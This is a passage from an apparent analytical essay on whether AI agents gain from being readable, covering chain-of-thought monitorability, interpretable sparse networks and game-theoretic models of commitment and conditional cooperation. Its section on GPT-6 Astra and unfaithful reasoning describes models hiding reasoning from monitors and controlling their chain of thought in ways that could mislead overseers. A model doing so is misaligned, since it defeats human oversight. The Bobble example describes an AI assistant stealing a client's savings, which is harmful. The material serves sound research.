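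Xiong and colleagues also warn that the score may overstate how much the reasoning reveals. The models that scored best attended more to the question and, when answering, less to the reasoning. Such a model may mention the hint in its chain of thought even if that text has little effect on its answer. A second test altered the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Its results mostly matched those of the first test for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

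### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the clearest recent case of a more capable model becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to the card, Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A model probably needs this control to mislead its monitors deliberately, though having it does not prove that Astra's reasoning is misleading.

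Press reports have suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which would let it do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, some of Astra's capability comes from reasoning that never appears in text, and OpenAI would have had to give up that capability to keep the reasoning readable. But OpenAI compared successive models that differ in many ways, so its comparison doesn't show how much capability a more readable Astra would have lost.

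Other developers describe smaller changes. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although it still considers the chain of thought legible and informative. It also found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the texts were of similar length. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more of this control than Mythos Preview. Its audits have found that unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in its more powerful models. These results come mostly from the developers' own tests, which differ too much to compare directly.

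Davies and Bearman argue that most leading developers appear to value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. OpenAI released Astra despite heavy scrutiny of its disclosure about the model, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to solve this problem.

### Networks with readable parts

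The largest measured cost comes from research on making the neural network itself understandable. A network computes its output from millions or billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Each part usually connects to many others, so it is hard to isolate the part responsible for a particular behaviour.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code at OpenAI, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights remained. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, and called the remaining part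 a circuit. They counted a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

The circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotations has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies this information to the end of the text. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand.

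These sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. The researchers see room for improvement, but they expect that sparse models will never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out training a leading model this way. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They could improve both capability and interpretability by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

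Understanding a circuit also showed how to make it fail. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model. They also predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and this attack worked even on dense models of similar capability. A rival could therefore study a readable model to find attacks on an unreadable one, so keeping a model unreadable does not fully protect it.

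*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes 125-million-parameter models whose units the researchers trained to act as clear-cut detectors. Pushing this training too hard made the output of some units constant, so they carried no information. Requiring each unit's output to vary by a minimum amount restored both the units' readability and the model's quality. Some of the apparent cost of legibility may therefore come from correctable faults in training, though the researchers trained each model only once.

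### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She urged people making high-stakes decisions to choose interpretable models rather than try to explain opaque ones.

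Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that some American courts use. Rudin argues this is because many models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. She adds that an interpretable model helps its builders notice mistakes in their data, so the next version may be more accurate.

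Rudin's argument doesn't contradict the results on sparse networks, because text and code don't come as a short list of meaningful features. No one has found a list of rules that can write software as well as a large language model. But an agent's decision whether to honour a deal may be much closer to her examples. If it depends only on the price, the delivery date and whether the counterpart has supplied a valid proof, a readable rule could perform as well as an opaque model. Such a rule could serve as the transparent routine proposed in the 2012 exchange.

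### Applying the numbers to rival agents

In these studies, making answers readable lowered accuracy by between almost nothing and about 35 percentage points, and readable networks needed 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. No study here isolates the loss from making reasoning readable.

K, the capability cost, is measured in payoffs, so these figures have to be converted before they can serve as values for K. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit, on the same scale as the standard payoffs, for each maths problem it solves, and attempts 100 problems for every bargain it strikes. If it solves 60 problems instead of 80, it loses 20, ten times the 2 it earns from mutual cooperation. With Kim and Lee's translator it would lose about 0.1, plus the cost of running the second model. The rate of pay is invented, and a different rate would change the result. If clients gave all their work to the most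 accurate agent, an agent could lose all its earnings after even a small drop in accuracy. The break-even cost depends on this conversion as well as on how often the agent meets counterparts that reward legibility.

The studies also did not verify how an agent will act, which a rival needs to know. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on problems with known answers, so they could correct it when it was wrong. An agent deciding whether to trust another has no known answers about what the other will do next. A correct solution to a maths problem also does not establish that the agent that wrote it will keep a promise. As with the trading bot, the cost of making a promise verifiable depends on what the agent promises.

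All the readers were human overseers, researchers or other models standing in for them, and many were weaker than the model they were reading. Overseers can also obtain access that a rival would lack. Roytburg and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Developers have a competitive reason to withhold the full text, since a rival could train its own model on it. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving the full text only to vetted outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers. A competing agent would have to rely on the summary, unless cryptographic proofs or secure hardware could verify the other agent's conduct with acceptable overhead.

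None of these studies puts legible and opaque agents in competition. The language models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested did play against one another, but in open-source games every player can read the other's program, so no player was opaque. The experiments reviewed here measure what a model loses by becoming readable, but not what it would gain from a counterpart that cooperates only with agents it can read.

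## Bargaining power gained and lost by being readable

Becoming readable can get an agent better or worse terms from the agents that read it, even if it loses no capability. Much depends on whether they learn what the agent values, such as how much it stands to gain from a deal, or its policy, the rule that determines which offers it accepts, or both. The two can differ. For example, a buyer might value a machine at 80 but follow a binding rule to refuse any price above 1.

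### A buyer and a seller

Suppose a seller makes a buyer one take-it-or-leave-it offer for an item that costs the seller nothing to supply. The buyer knows what the item is worth to them, but the seller knows only that this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A price of p sells with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller earns p(100 − p)/100 on average. The best price is 50, which earns the seller 25 on average. Half of all buyers accept, and those who do gain 25 on average, so a buyer's expected gain is 12.5.

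If the seller can read the buyer's value, it asks for exactly that amount and the buyer gains nothing. But if the buyer also has a binding policy of refusing any price above 1, and the seller can read that too, the seller does best to ask 1, because any higher price earns it nothing. A buyer who values the item at 80 then keeps nearly all the gain.

| What the seller can read | Price it asks | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
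|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| The value | The value | 0 | 50 |
| The value and the binding limit of 1 | 1, or the value if lower | 49 | 1 |
| Only the binding limit of 1 | 1 | 49 | 1 |

The bargaining loss L in the inequality for when legibility is worthwhile is therefore 12.5 if only the buyer's value is readable, and about −36.5 if the limit is readable. Once the seller knows the limit, knowing the value as well makes almost no difference.

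A buyer's price limit works only if the buyer cannot reconsider it. A buyer who values the item at 80 and refuses a price of 30 gives up a gain of 50, so a buyer who judged each offer on its merits would accept. It is easier for a program than for a person to show that it will not reconsider.

Source code may reveal values, a policy or both. Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI managing its donations to other charities. If the code estimates what each recipient's work is worth and pays up to that amount, applicants can read the charity's values and ask for the maximum. If it follows a fixed rule, such as matching other donors' gifts up to a ceiling, they learn little beyond the rule. Oesterheld notes that the charity could also deploy the system without disclosing how it works.

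### What opacity protects

Economists call the opaque buyer's gain of 12.5 an information rent. The seller cannot distinguish a buyer who values the item at 95 from one who values it at 55, so both pay 50. An agent that reveals its exact value to a counterpart who sets the price loses this rent.

However, keeping the value private reduces the pair's combined gain by 12.5 on average, because buyers with values below 50 refuse the deal. When the seller can read the value, every deal goes through and the seller gains 25, half from the buyer's old rent and half from the rescued deals. If the buyer could disclose its value only on condition that the seller shared the gain, both might be better off.

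Partial disclosure can help both sides. Suppose the seller can verify only whether the buyer's value is above or below 50. It still asks 50 from the upper group, who all accept, but asks 25 from the lower group, half of whom accept. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to about 15.6, and the seller's from 25 to about 31.3, because the upper group pays the same price as before and some of the lower group now buys. The disclosure has to be verifiable, because otherwise every buyer would claim a low value.

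Opacity also protects moves that work only as surprises. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand gains nothing if the opponent knows the hand is weak. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent can read their next move loses every round.

A player can reveal its policy without revealing its next move. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, imagine a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent that learns only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one that can also predict the robot's random number generator wins every time. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player that randomises in the best proportions loses nothing by publishing them, as long as opponents can't predict the random draws. A player that bluffs too often does lose by publishing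 its policy, because opponents can exploit the mistake without first having to notice the pattern.

### What a visible commitment gains

The argument that being readable can increase bargaining power goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can raise its profit by committing to a larger output than it would otherwise choose. Thomas Schelling generalised the point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), focusing on military conflict, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) recount in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. An agent that visibly commits to an action changes what the other side can get, and so what the other side does.

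Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. Each cell of the table lists the first firm's payoff, then the second firm's.

| | Second firm produces a moderate amount | Second firm produces a small amount |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm produces a moderate amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **First firm produces a large amount** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If neither firm can see the other's choice, the first firm does better with moderate output whatever the second does. The second firm's best reply is also moderate output, and both earn 6. If the first firm moves first and the second can see its choice, the first firm produces a large amount. The second then cuts back, because it earns 2 with small output and 1 with moderate output. The first firm earns 7 instead of 6, while the second earns 2 instead of 6.

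The second firm has more information than before but earns less. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute the loss to the first firm knowing that the second is watching. If the second firm had watched in secret, the first would have produced a moderate amount and both would have earned 6.

The buyer's limit is a slightly different kind of commitment, since it rules out certain actions without requiring a particular one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) analyses such commitments and concludes that their exact form matters more than simply being able to commit. For example, if the seller can also read the buyer's value, a limit of 1 gives the buyer 49 on average, while a limit of 90 gives it only 0.5.

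The gain may also disappear if both sides commit. A seller committed to refusing any price below 99 would never make a deal with a buyer committed to refusing any price above 1, and each would have done better against a counterpart that could still adjust.

### Someone has to look

A commitment that nobody reads can leave a buyer worse off than no commitment. Suppose some sellers read the buyer's limit and ask 1, while the rest do not read it and ask 50. The committed buyer refuses every price of 50, including offers it would have profited from. An opaque buyer without the limit gains 12.5 from either kind of seller. The commitment leaves the buyer better off only if at least just over a quarter of sellers read it.

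Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make a similar calculation for the two firms when the first knows only the probability that its rival will see its output. If that probability is at least three quarters, the first firm can commit to a large output, and the second produces less even when it cannot see the first firm's choice. If the probability is two thirds or less, both firms choose moderate output, as they would with no observation at all. Between two thirds and three quarters, the game has no equilibrium in which the first firm chooses a single output with certainty.

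In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that the first firm can lose this gain if the second firm always looks but its view is slightly unreliable. If the second firm is certain that the first has chosen a large output, it will treat any report of moderate output as an error and keep its own output small. The first firm could then earn 10 by switching to moderate output. Large output is therefore not stable, and in the only equilibrium without randomising, both firms earn 6.

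The same problem arises when the follower must pay to observe the leader's move. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, point out that a follower who can work out what the leader did learns nothing by paying to see it. The follower therefore never looks, and the leader has no reason to act differently than it would unobserved.

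Morgan and Várdy studied contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as pressure groups lobbying over a piece of legislation. One rival, the leader, moves first, and the follower can pay to observe the leader's effort but not how well it worked. Any cost of observation, however small, eliminates the value of moving first. The leader could give the follower a reason to look by randomising its effort, but one particular level always earns the leader more than any other, so it has no incentive to randomise.

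In a tournament, by contrast, the follower can observe the result. Morgan and Várdy give the example of a long jumper who can see how far a rival jumped, but not how hard the rival tried. Luck affects the distance, so the distance is worth seeing even when the effort is predictable, and the leader keeps the whole value of commitment if the cost of looking is low enough. This suggests that counterparts are more likely to read a legible agent if doing so reveals something they could not have deduced from its incentives.

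Morgan and Vardy (2013) found the same fragility in standard models of competition between firms, including price-setting models. When looking had a small cost, equilibrium payoffs were the same as with no observation. Commitment regained its value when they assumed that players are not perfectly rational.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. His game always has one that is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small.

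The two firms have a similar equilibrium when looking is costly. Suppose looking costs the second firm 0.1. In equilibrium, the first firm produces a large amount 95% of the time and a moderate amount 5% of the time. The second firm looks 75% of the time and otherwise produces a small amount without looking. When it looks and finds moderate output, it can respond with moderate output and earn 6 instead of 4. This happens 5% of the time, so looking gains it 0.1 on average, which equals the cost. The first firm averages 7 whichever amount it produces, because moderate output earns 6 when the second firm looks and 10 when it doesn't. The first firm therefore keeps the full gain from commitment, but it must occasionally produce the moderate amount to give the second firm a reason to look.

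Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium players will reach. Oechssler and Schlag analysed Bagwell's noisy game under a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes. Nearly all could lead to the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage, and often that was the only possible outcome. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players in a laboratory experiment, where people played four versions of a similar game with different signal quality.

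Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the fragility results seldom apply outside the models, because they require the follower to be completely certain of what the leader will do. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so looking has some value, which depends on the amount of doubt. In the two-firm game, a 5% chance that the first firm has chosen moderate output makes looking worth 0.1, so the follower would still not look if inspection cost more than that. Counterparts probably have more doubt about an AI agent than about a familiar competitor, particularly when they cannot tell who configured the agent.

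*Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* (2016) models a population in which neither displaying a commitment nor reading one is free. It calls the assumption that both are free and reliable the "Achilles' heel" of earlier theories.

The reader may also see a policy only through a few past decisions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that a leader's best commitment against a follower who knows it exactly can do much worse when the follower has only a limited number of observations. In other games the leader can gain, because limited observations sometimes lead the follower to a response the leader prefers.

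### An opaque agent reading a legible one

In a program game each side reads the other, but in many deals only one side is readable, for example when a person hires an AI agent or a company with secret software negotiates with one whose software is public. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model this situation in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. One player can pay a fixed cost to simulate the other, learn exactly what it will do, and play the best response. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated.

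In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of hiring an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If the AI defects, Bobble takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects it to defect and declines, so neither side gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. The two can settle on the following:

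- Bobble instructs the AI to defect 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice $7,000 on average in stolen savings, the same as the programmer's fee.
- Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. Bobble therefore gets away with defecting one time in six, which earns it an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which Bobble cooperates less than 28% of the time, so checking isn't worth $7,000 to Alice and she declines without it.

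Bobble has good reason to bring the cost of simulating it below $20,000, since above that Alice never hires it. It has no direct reason to pay for further reductions, because it averages $25,000 at any cost below $20,000. Alice also simulates five times in six at any such cost, since that rate depends only on how much Bobble is tempted to defect. But she does gain from further reductions. If the cost fell from $7,000 to $2,000, Bobble would defect 2% of the time and her average gain would rise to $22,500.

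Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which, if the readable player could commit to an action in advance, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the ordinary game. If simulation takes few enough resources, such a game has an equilibrium that is better for both players.

The readable player can also gain at the reader's expense. In one of their games, the readable player chooses between two actions. The first is better for the readable player whatever the reader does, and it leads to a payoff of 2 for the reader and 1 for the readable player. If the reader is sure to look, the readable player can choose the second action, and the reader's best reply then gives the reader 1 and the readable player 2. Being able to look therefore leaves the reader worse off, even if looking is free and voluntary.

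In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One equilibrium favours the first driver and another favours the second. If somebody pays one driver to read the other, the equilibrium that favours the reader disappears, because the readable driver can go straight, knowing that the reader will see this and swerve.

When two players' interests are directly opposed, legibility hurts the one being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a whole number between 1 and N. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. With ten numbers and no simulation, the second player can choose at random and win nine times out of ten, for an average gain of 0.8 per game. If the first player can simulate the second for free, the second loses every time. Kovařík and colleagues show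 that in games of pure opposition, the simulated player is never better off than it would be without simulation, whatever simulation costs.

Being readable can leave both players worse off. In another example, one player proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. Its partner would keep the profit in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The proposer could guess the password and steal the money, but a wrong guess means jail, so it does not try. If it can easily simulate its partner's choice of password, it will steal the money. The partner expects this and never joins the business, so neither earns the 100.

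A password has to stay secret even when both sides would like to trust each other. The partner could still show that it will join, share the profit and choose a random password, as long as the reader cannot see which password it chooses. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, both sides do better when the reader sees only the partner's policy than when it sees the partner's exact move.

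### Reading the policy without seeing the dice

Hiding the random draw also gives the readable side an opportunity to cheat. In a variant of the investment example from Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice can lend money to Bob, whose robot either cooperates, earning each of them $20,000, or steals her $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates, but not what it will do this time.

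Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If Alice reads the robot's policy and then gives her best reply, he can send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, because lending is still worthwhile to her. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where she expects only to break even from lending. But Alice would then have paid $2,000 to read the policy and gained nothing. She therefore won't pay to read it, and she won't lend without reading it, so the outcome is the same as if the robot had been opaque.

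The buyer with a limit of 1 faces the same difficulty. It leaves the seller at most 1, so a seller that has to pay 2 to read its policy loses money on the deal. If reading is expensive, a readable agent has to leave its counterpart enough to cover the cost, and it needs some way to stop itself from taking that amount back. A reader that pays before bargaining is vulnerable because it cannot recover the money.

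Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of reading cannot help both sides in any game where the readable player sees the reader's move before choosing its own. It can help both when Alice has an intermediate option that the robot can't distinguish from full trust. For example, she might hold the money in an account that earns less but is harder to steal from. Cooperation would then earn each side $10,000, and theft would cost her $25,000. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches to this option and Bob's earnings fall by more than half. So Bob has the robot cooperate about 88% of the time, and lending in full still earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average before the cost of reading. Bob usually sends this robot and occasionally one that always steals, which gives Alice a reason to read. If reading is cheap enough, both sides profit.

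These results assume that Alice always makes the best reply to what she reads. If she could commit to rejecting any robot that cooperated less than 100% of the time, Bob would gain nothing from the 99% version. Such a rule is hard to design because a reader that punishes every small shortfall also loses worthwhile deals. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says it is unclear how much a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

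### Whether more transparency helps

Greater transparency can create a deal that would not otherwise happen, shift gains from one side to the other, or destroy a deal that depended on a secret. It also exposes readable agents to extortion, since a reader may learn what an agent most wants to avoid losing. There is no simple rule for predicting which effect will dominate. Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 and again in 2024 that deciding whether simulation improves the outcome of an arbitrary game is computationally hard, so they look for classes of games where they can predict its effect.

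A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how conflicts involving advanced AI could cause suffering, disputed the idea that CLR's researchers think more transparency is good for cooperation between AI systems. Commenting in a personal capacity on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview by Thomas and Eli, the researcher said that they and others at CLR saw trade-offs and were uncertain whether a marginal increase would be good on balance. They still accepted that transparency lets agents reach some efficient outcomes they could not reach otherwise.

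The theorems show that better equilibria exist when the only problem is a lack of trust in the readable side, but not that agents will reach them. In the 2024 paper, each equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when one player can read the other's policy, and reading may add new ones that are worse for both. In the investment example, Alice could still decline without reading the other player's policy, even though a profitable arrangement was available.

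## When conditional cooperation repays the cost of being readable

Making an agent's policy readable can win it better terms, but only from counterparts that read the policy and respond to it. Whether legibility is worthwhile therefore depends on how many counterparts reward it, how accurately they read, and how they treat agents they cannot read. The philosopher David Gauthier analysed the first two factors in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), aiming to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even for somebody who cares only about their own interests.

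### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates conditionally. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) explains that it estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, and cooperates if it expects to earn more by doing so than it would from mutual defection.

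Suppose first that agents are transparent, meaning that they can all see each other's dispositions. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Under the standard payoffs, a conditional cooperator earns 2 when it meets another and 0 when it meets a maximiser, so it averages 2r. A maximiser always earns 0, because conditional cooperators recognise it and defect. The conditional cooperator therefore does better whenever r is above zero.

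If agents are opaque, conditional cooperators can't tell whom to trust, so they must cooperate with everybody or nobody. If they cooperate with everybody, each averages 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1, while a maximiser averages 3r, so the maximiser is always ahead by 1.

Gauthier thought that real people are translucent, which is somewhere in between. Others can judge a translucent person's disposition better than by guessing, but they make mistakes. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a maximiser fools a conditional cooperator into cooperating. All other encounters end in mutual defection, which pays 0. The average payoffs are then:

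- A conditional cooperator earns 2 from a fraction rp of its encounters and −1 from a fraction (1 − r)q, for an average of 2rp − (1 − r)q.
- A maximiser earns 3 from a fraction rq of its encounters, for an average of 3rq.

The conditional cooperator's advantage is

2rp − (1 − r)q − 3rq = 2r(p − q) − q

which is positive if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r). If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as maximisers fool them. If only a tenth are, they need to do so more than six times as often. If readers can't tell the two types apart at all, p equals q and the advantage is −q, however many conditional cooperators there are.

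### The break-even cost

Gauthier's agents don't pay to be translucent. An AI agent may have to give up some capability, so we extend his calculation by subtracting a cost c from the conditional cooperator's payoff in each encounter. We assume that its rival stays opaque and pays nothing. The extension and the numbers below are our own arithmetic. Legibility is then worthwhile if

r > (c + q) / (2(p − q))

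provided that p is greater than q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the advantage is 1.6r − 0.1 − c. At c = 0.5, legible cooperators come out ahead only if they make up more than 37.5% of the population. The table shows the share they need for other values.

| Chance that cooperators recognise each other (p) | Chance that a defector fools one (q) | Share needed if c = 0 | Share needed if c = 0.5 | Share needed if c = 1 |
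|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Any | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | Any | 28% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% | 37.5% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 87.5% | Impossible |

With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and c = 0.5, conditional cooperators must make up 37.5% of the population to recover the cost of being readable. Eliminating deception alone (q = 0) lowers that share to 28%, while perfect recognition between cooperators alone (p = 1) lowers it only to 33%. An agent with a limited budget for reading others more accurately should therefore first try to avoid trusting defectors.

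Legibility can't repay a cost c greater than 2p − 3q, which is 1.5 in the main example, even if everybody else is a conditional cooperator. At the invented rate of pay used earlier, the system with a separate translator, which lost about 0.1 per bargain, would need r above 12.5%. No share of cooperators would be large enough to make up for the loss of 20 from training a single model to be readable. Losses in bargaining and the expense of showing and reading can also be included in c, if they are measured per encounter.

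The formula leaves out cases where one conditional cooperator recognises another but isn't recognised in return, so the first cooperates and the second defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation. Under the standard payoffs, this mistake doesn't change the result if p is each agent's own chance of recognising the other. If that chance is 0.9 for each, independently, both cooperate 81% of the time and only one cooperates 18% of the time. The two agents' average payoff when only one cooperates is 1, so the overall average is 1.8, the same as 2p. If the payoff for being exploited were lower, these mistakes would reduce the cooperators' average.

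Franssen also argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. Mintoff discusses a related objection, that Gauthier lets each person treat others' dispositions as fixed when choosing their own, although he holds that people choosing whether to cooperate must take account of one another's choices. Treating others' dispositions as fixed amounts to treating r as given in our calculation.

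This assumption is reasonable for a small firm that deploys one agent in an existing market, but less so for a few large developers whose designs determine how most agents behave. In the main example, if everyone chooses at once and c is 0.5, it is stable for all agents to be legible cooperators and also stable for all to be opaque defectors. An agent that switches alone to opaque defection in the first case loses 1 per encounter, and one that switches alone to legible cooperation in the second loses 0.6. Gauthier's condition doesn't determine which outcome the developers should expect.

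### How readers treat agents they cannot read

The value of legibility also depends on what readers do by default. Suppose every counterpart is a conditional cooperator that can read legible agents perfectly. The table shows what three kinds of agent earn from these counterparts.

| What readers do with an unreadable agent | Legible conditional cooperator | Opaque agent that cooperates | Opaque agent that defects |
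|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 − c | −1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | 2 − c | 2 | 3 |

If readers defect against agents they can't read, legibility is better at any cost c below 2. If they cooperate with such agents, opacity is better even for an agent that means to cooperate, since it gets 2 without the cost. Opacity can also be better when readers are less trusting. If they cooperate with an unreadable agent with probability h, an opaque defector averages 3h. At c = 0.5, this exceeds the legible cooperator's 1.5 once h is above one half.

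A reader might still have good reason to trust an agent it can't read, because some opaque agents may be conditional cooperators that can read the reader and will return its trust. If a fraction g of opaque agents do this and the rest defect, trusting one earns the reader 2g − (1 − g) on average. Defecting earns 0, because the conditional cooperators see this and defect too. Trusting is therefore better if g is greater than one third. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would apply the same threshold, because it cooperates whenever it expects to earn more than it would from mutual defection.

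This trust undermines itself, however, because an opaque agent that readers trust can earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and nobody can see that it has switched. As more agents defect, g falls until trusting opaque agents is no longer worthwhile. *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where leaders act first and responders reply. Once the mix of types has settled, every opaque responder takes the action with the highest payoff for itself, and any leader that can read transparent responders expects opaque ones to do this. An unseen commitment can't influence leaders, so an opaque responder has no reason to keep it.

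DUPOC defects by default. Critch and colleagues argue that such programs can give other agents an incentive to cooperate and be legible without letting anyone exploit them. They point out that DUPOC cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with verifiable cooperators, so it rewards agents for rewarding legibility as well as for being legible.

Under the standard payoffs, an opponent earns 2 from DUPOC if it cooperates legibly, 0 if it defects, and −1 if it cooperates illegibly. If the rest of the population always defects, an agent gains 2 from legible cooperation in each encounter with a DUPOC and nothing in the others. Legibility is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the agent's average payoff per encounter by no more than 2r, where r is the share of DUPOCs. This is the top row of the break-even table, because a proof can't deceive DUPOC and we assume that every legible agent supplies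 a short enough proof.

The claim about exploitation is a theorem if DUPOC's proof system is sound, but the claim about incentives needs qualification. DUPOC treats an agent that always cooperates as well as one that cooperates only with cooperators, so it gives agents no reason to protect themselves against defectors. It also exploits some well-meaning agents. CUPOD with the same search limit earns −1 against it, as Critch and colleagues conjectured and Duclaux and colleagues later proved. And DUPOC forgoes gains whenever more than a third of the opaque agents it meets would have reciprocated cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider it an open problem whether a population containing DUPOCs would come to consist entirely of agents that reward legible cooperation.

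Critch and colleagues describe CIMCIC, a reader slightly less demanding than DUPOC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Any opponent that passes DUPOC's test also passes this one, since a proof that the opponent will cooperate needs only a few more lines to become a proof of this implication. No opponent can exploit CIMCIC either, and with large enough search limits it cooperates with both a copy of itself and DUPOC.

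### Two cooperators waiting for each other

Gauthier's argument assumes that two conditional cooperators who recognise each other will cooperate. Mintoff objects that this doesn't follow. Each knows the other will cooperate if it expects cooperation, but that gives neither one grounds to expect cooperation. Each may wait for the other to commit, and they may never cooperate.

One solution is to define a constrained maximiser as somebody who cooperates only with other constrained maximisers. Mintoff rejects this definition as circular, since nobody could apply it without already knowing who counts as one. He also considers the philosopher Richmond Campbell's proposal to find some other property that cooperators have and straightforward maximisers lack. One of Campbell's candidates is a readiness to return cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the other player moves first. A straightforward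 maximiser lacks this readiness, since defecting after the other player has cooperated gives a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

The program CliqueBot avoids the circularity by checking its opponent's text. Two copies of DUPOC start in the position Mintoff describes, but by Löb's theorem they cooperate if their search limit is large enough. Gauthier's assumption therefore holds for agents that reason this way, though not for every pair of agents that know each other to be conditional cooperators.

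Critch and colleagues suggest that human organisations could do something similar. Two companies would inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that they will both cooperate. If each is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. But if they have been cooperating only because neither understood the other well enough to predict defection, becoming open could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider first becoming more like DUPOC and less like CUPOD.

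### Danielson's moral robots

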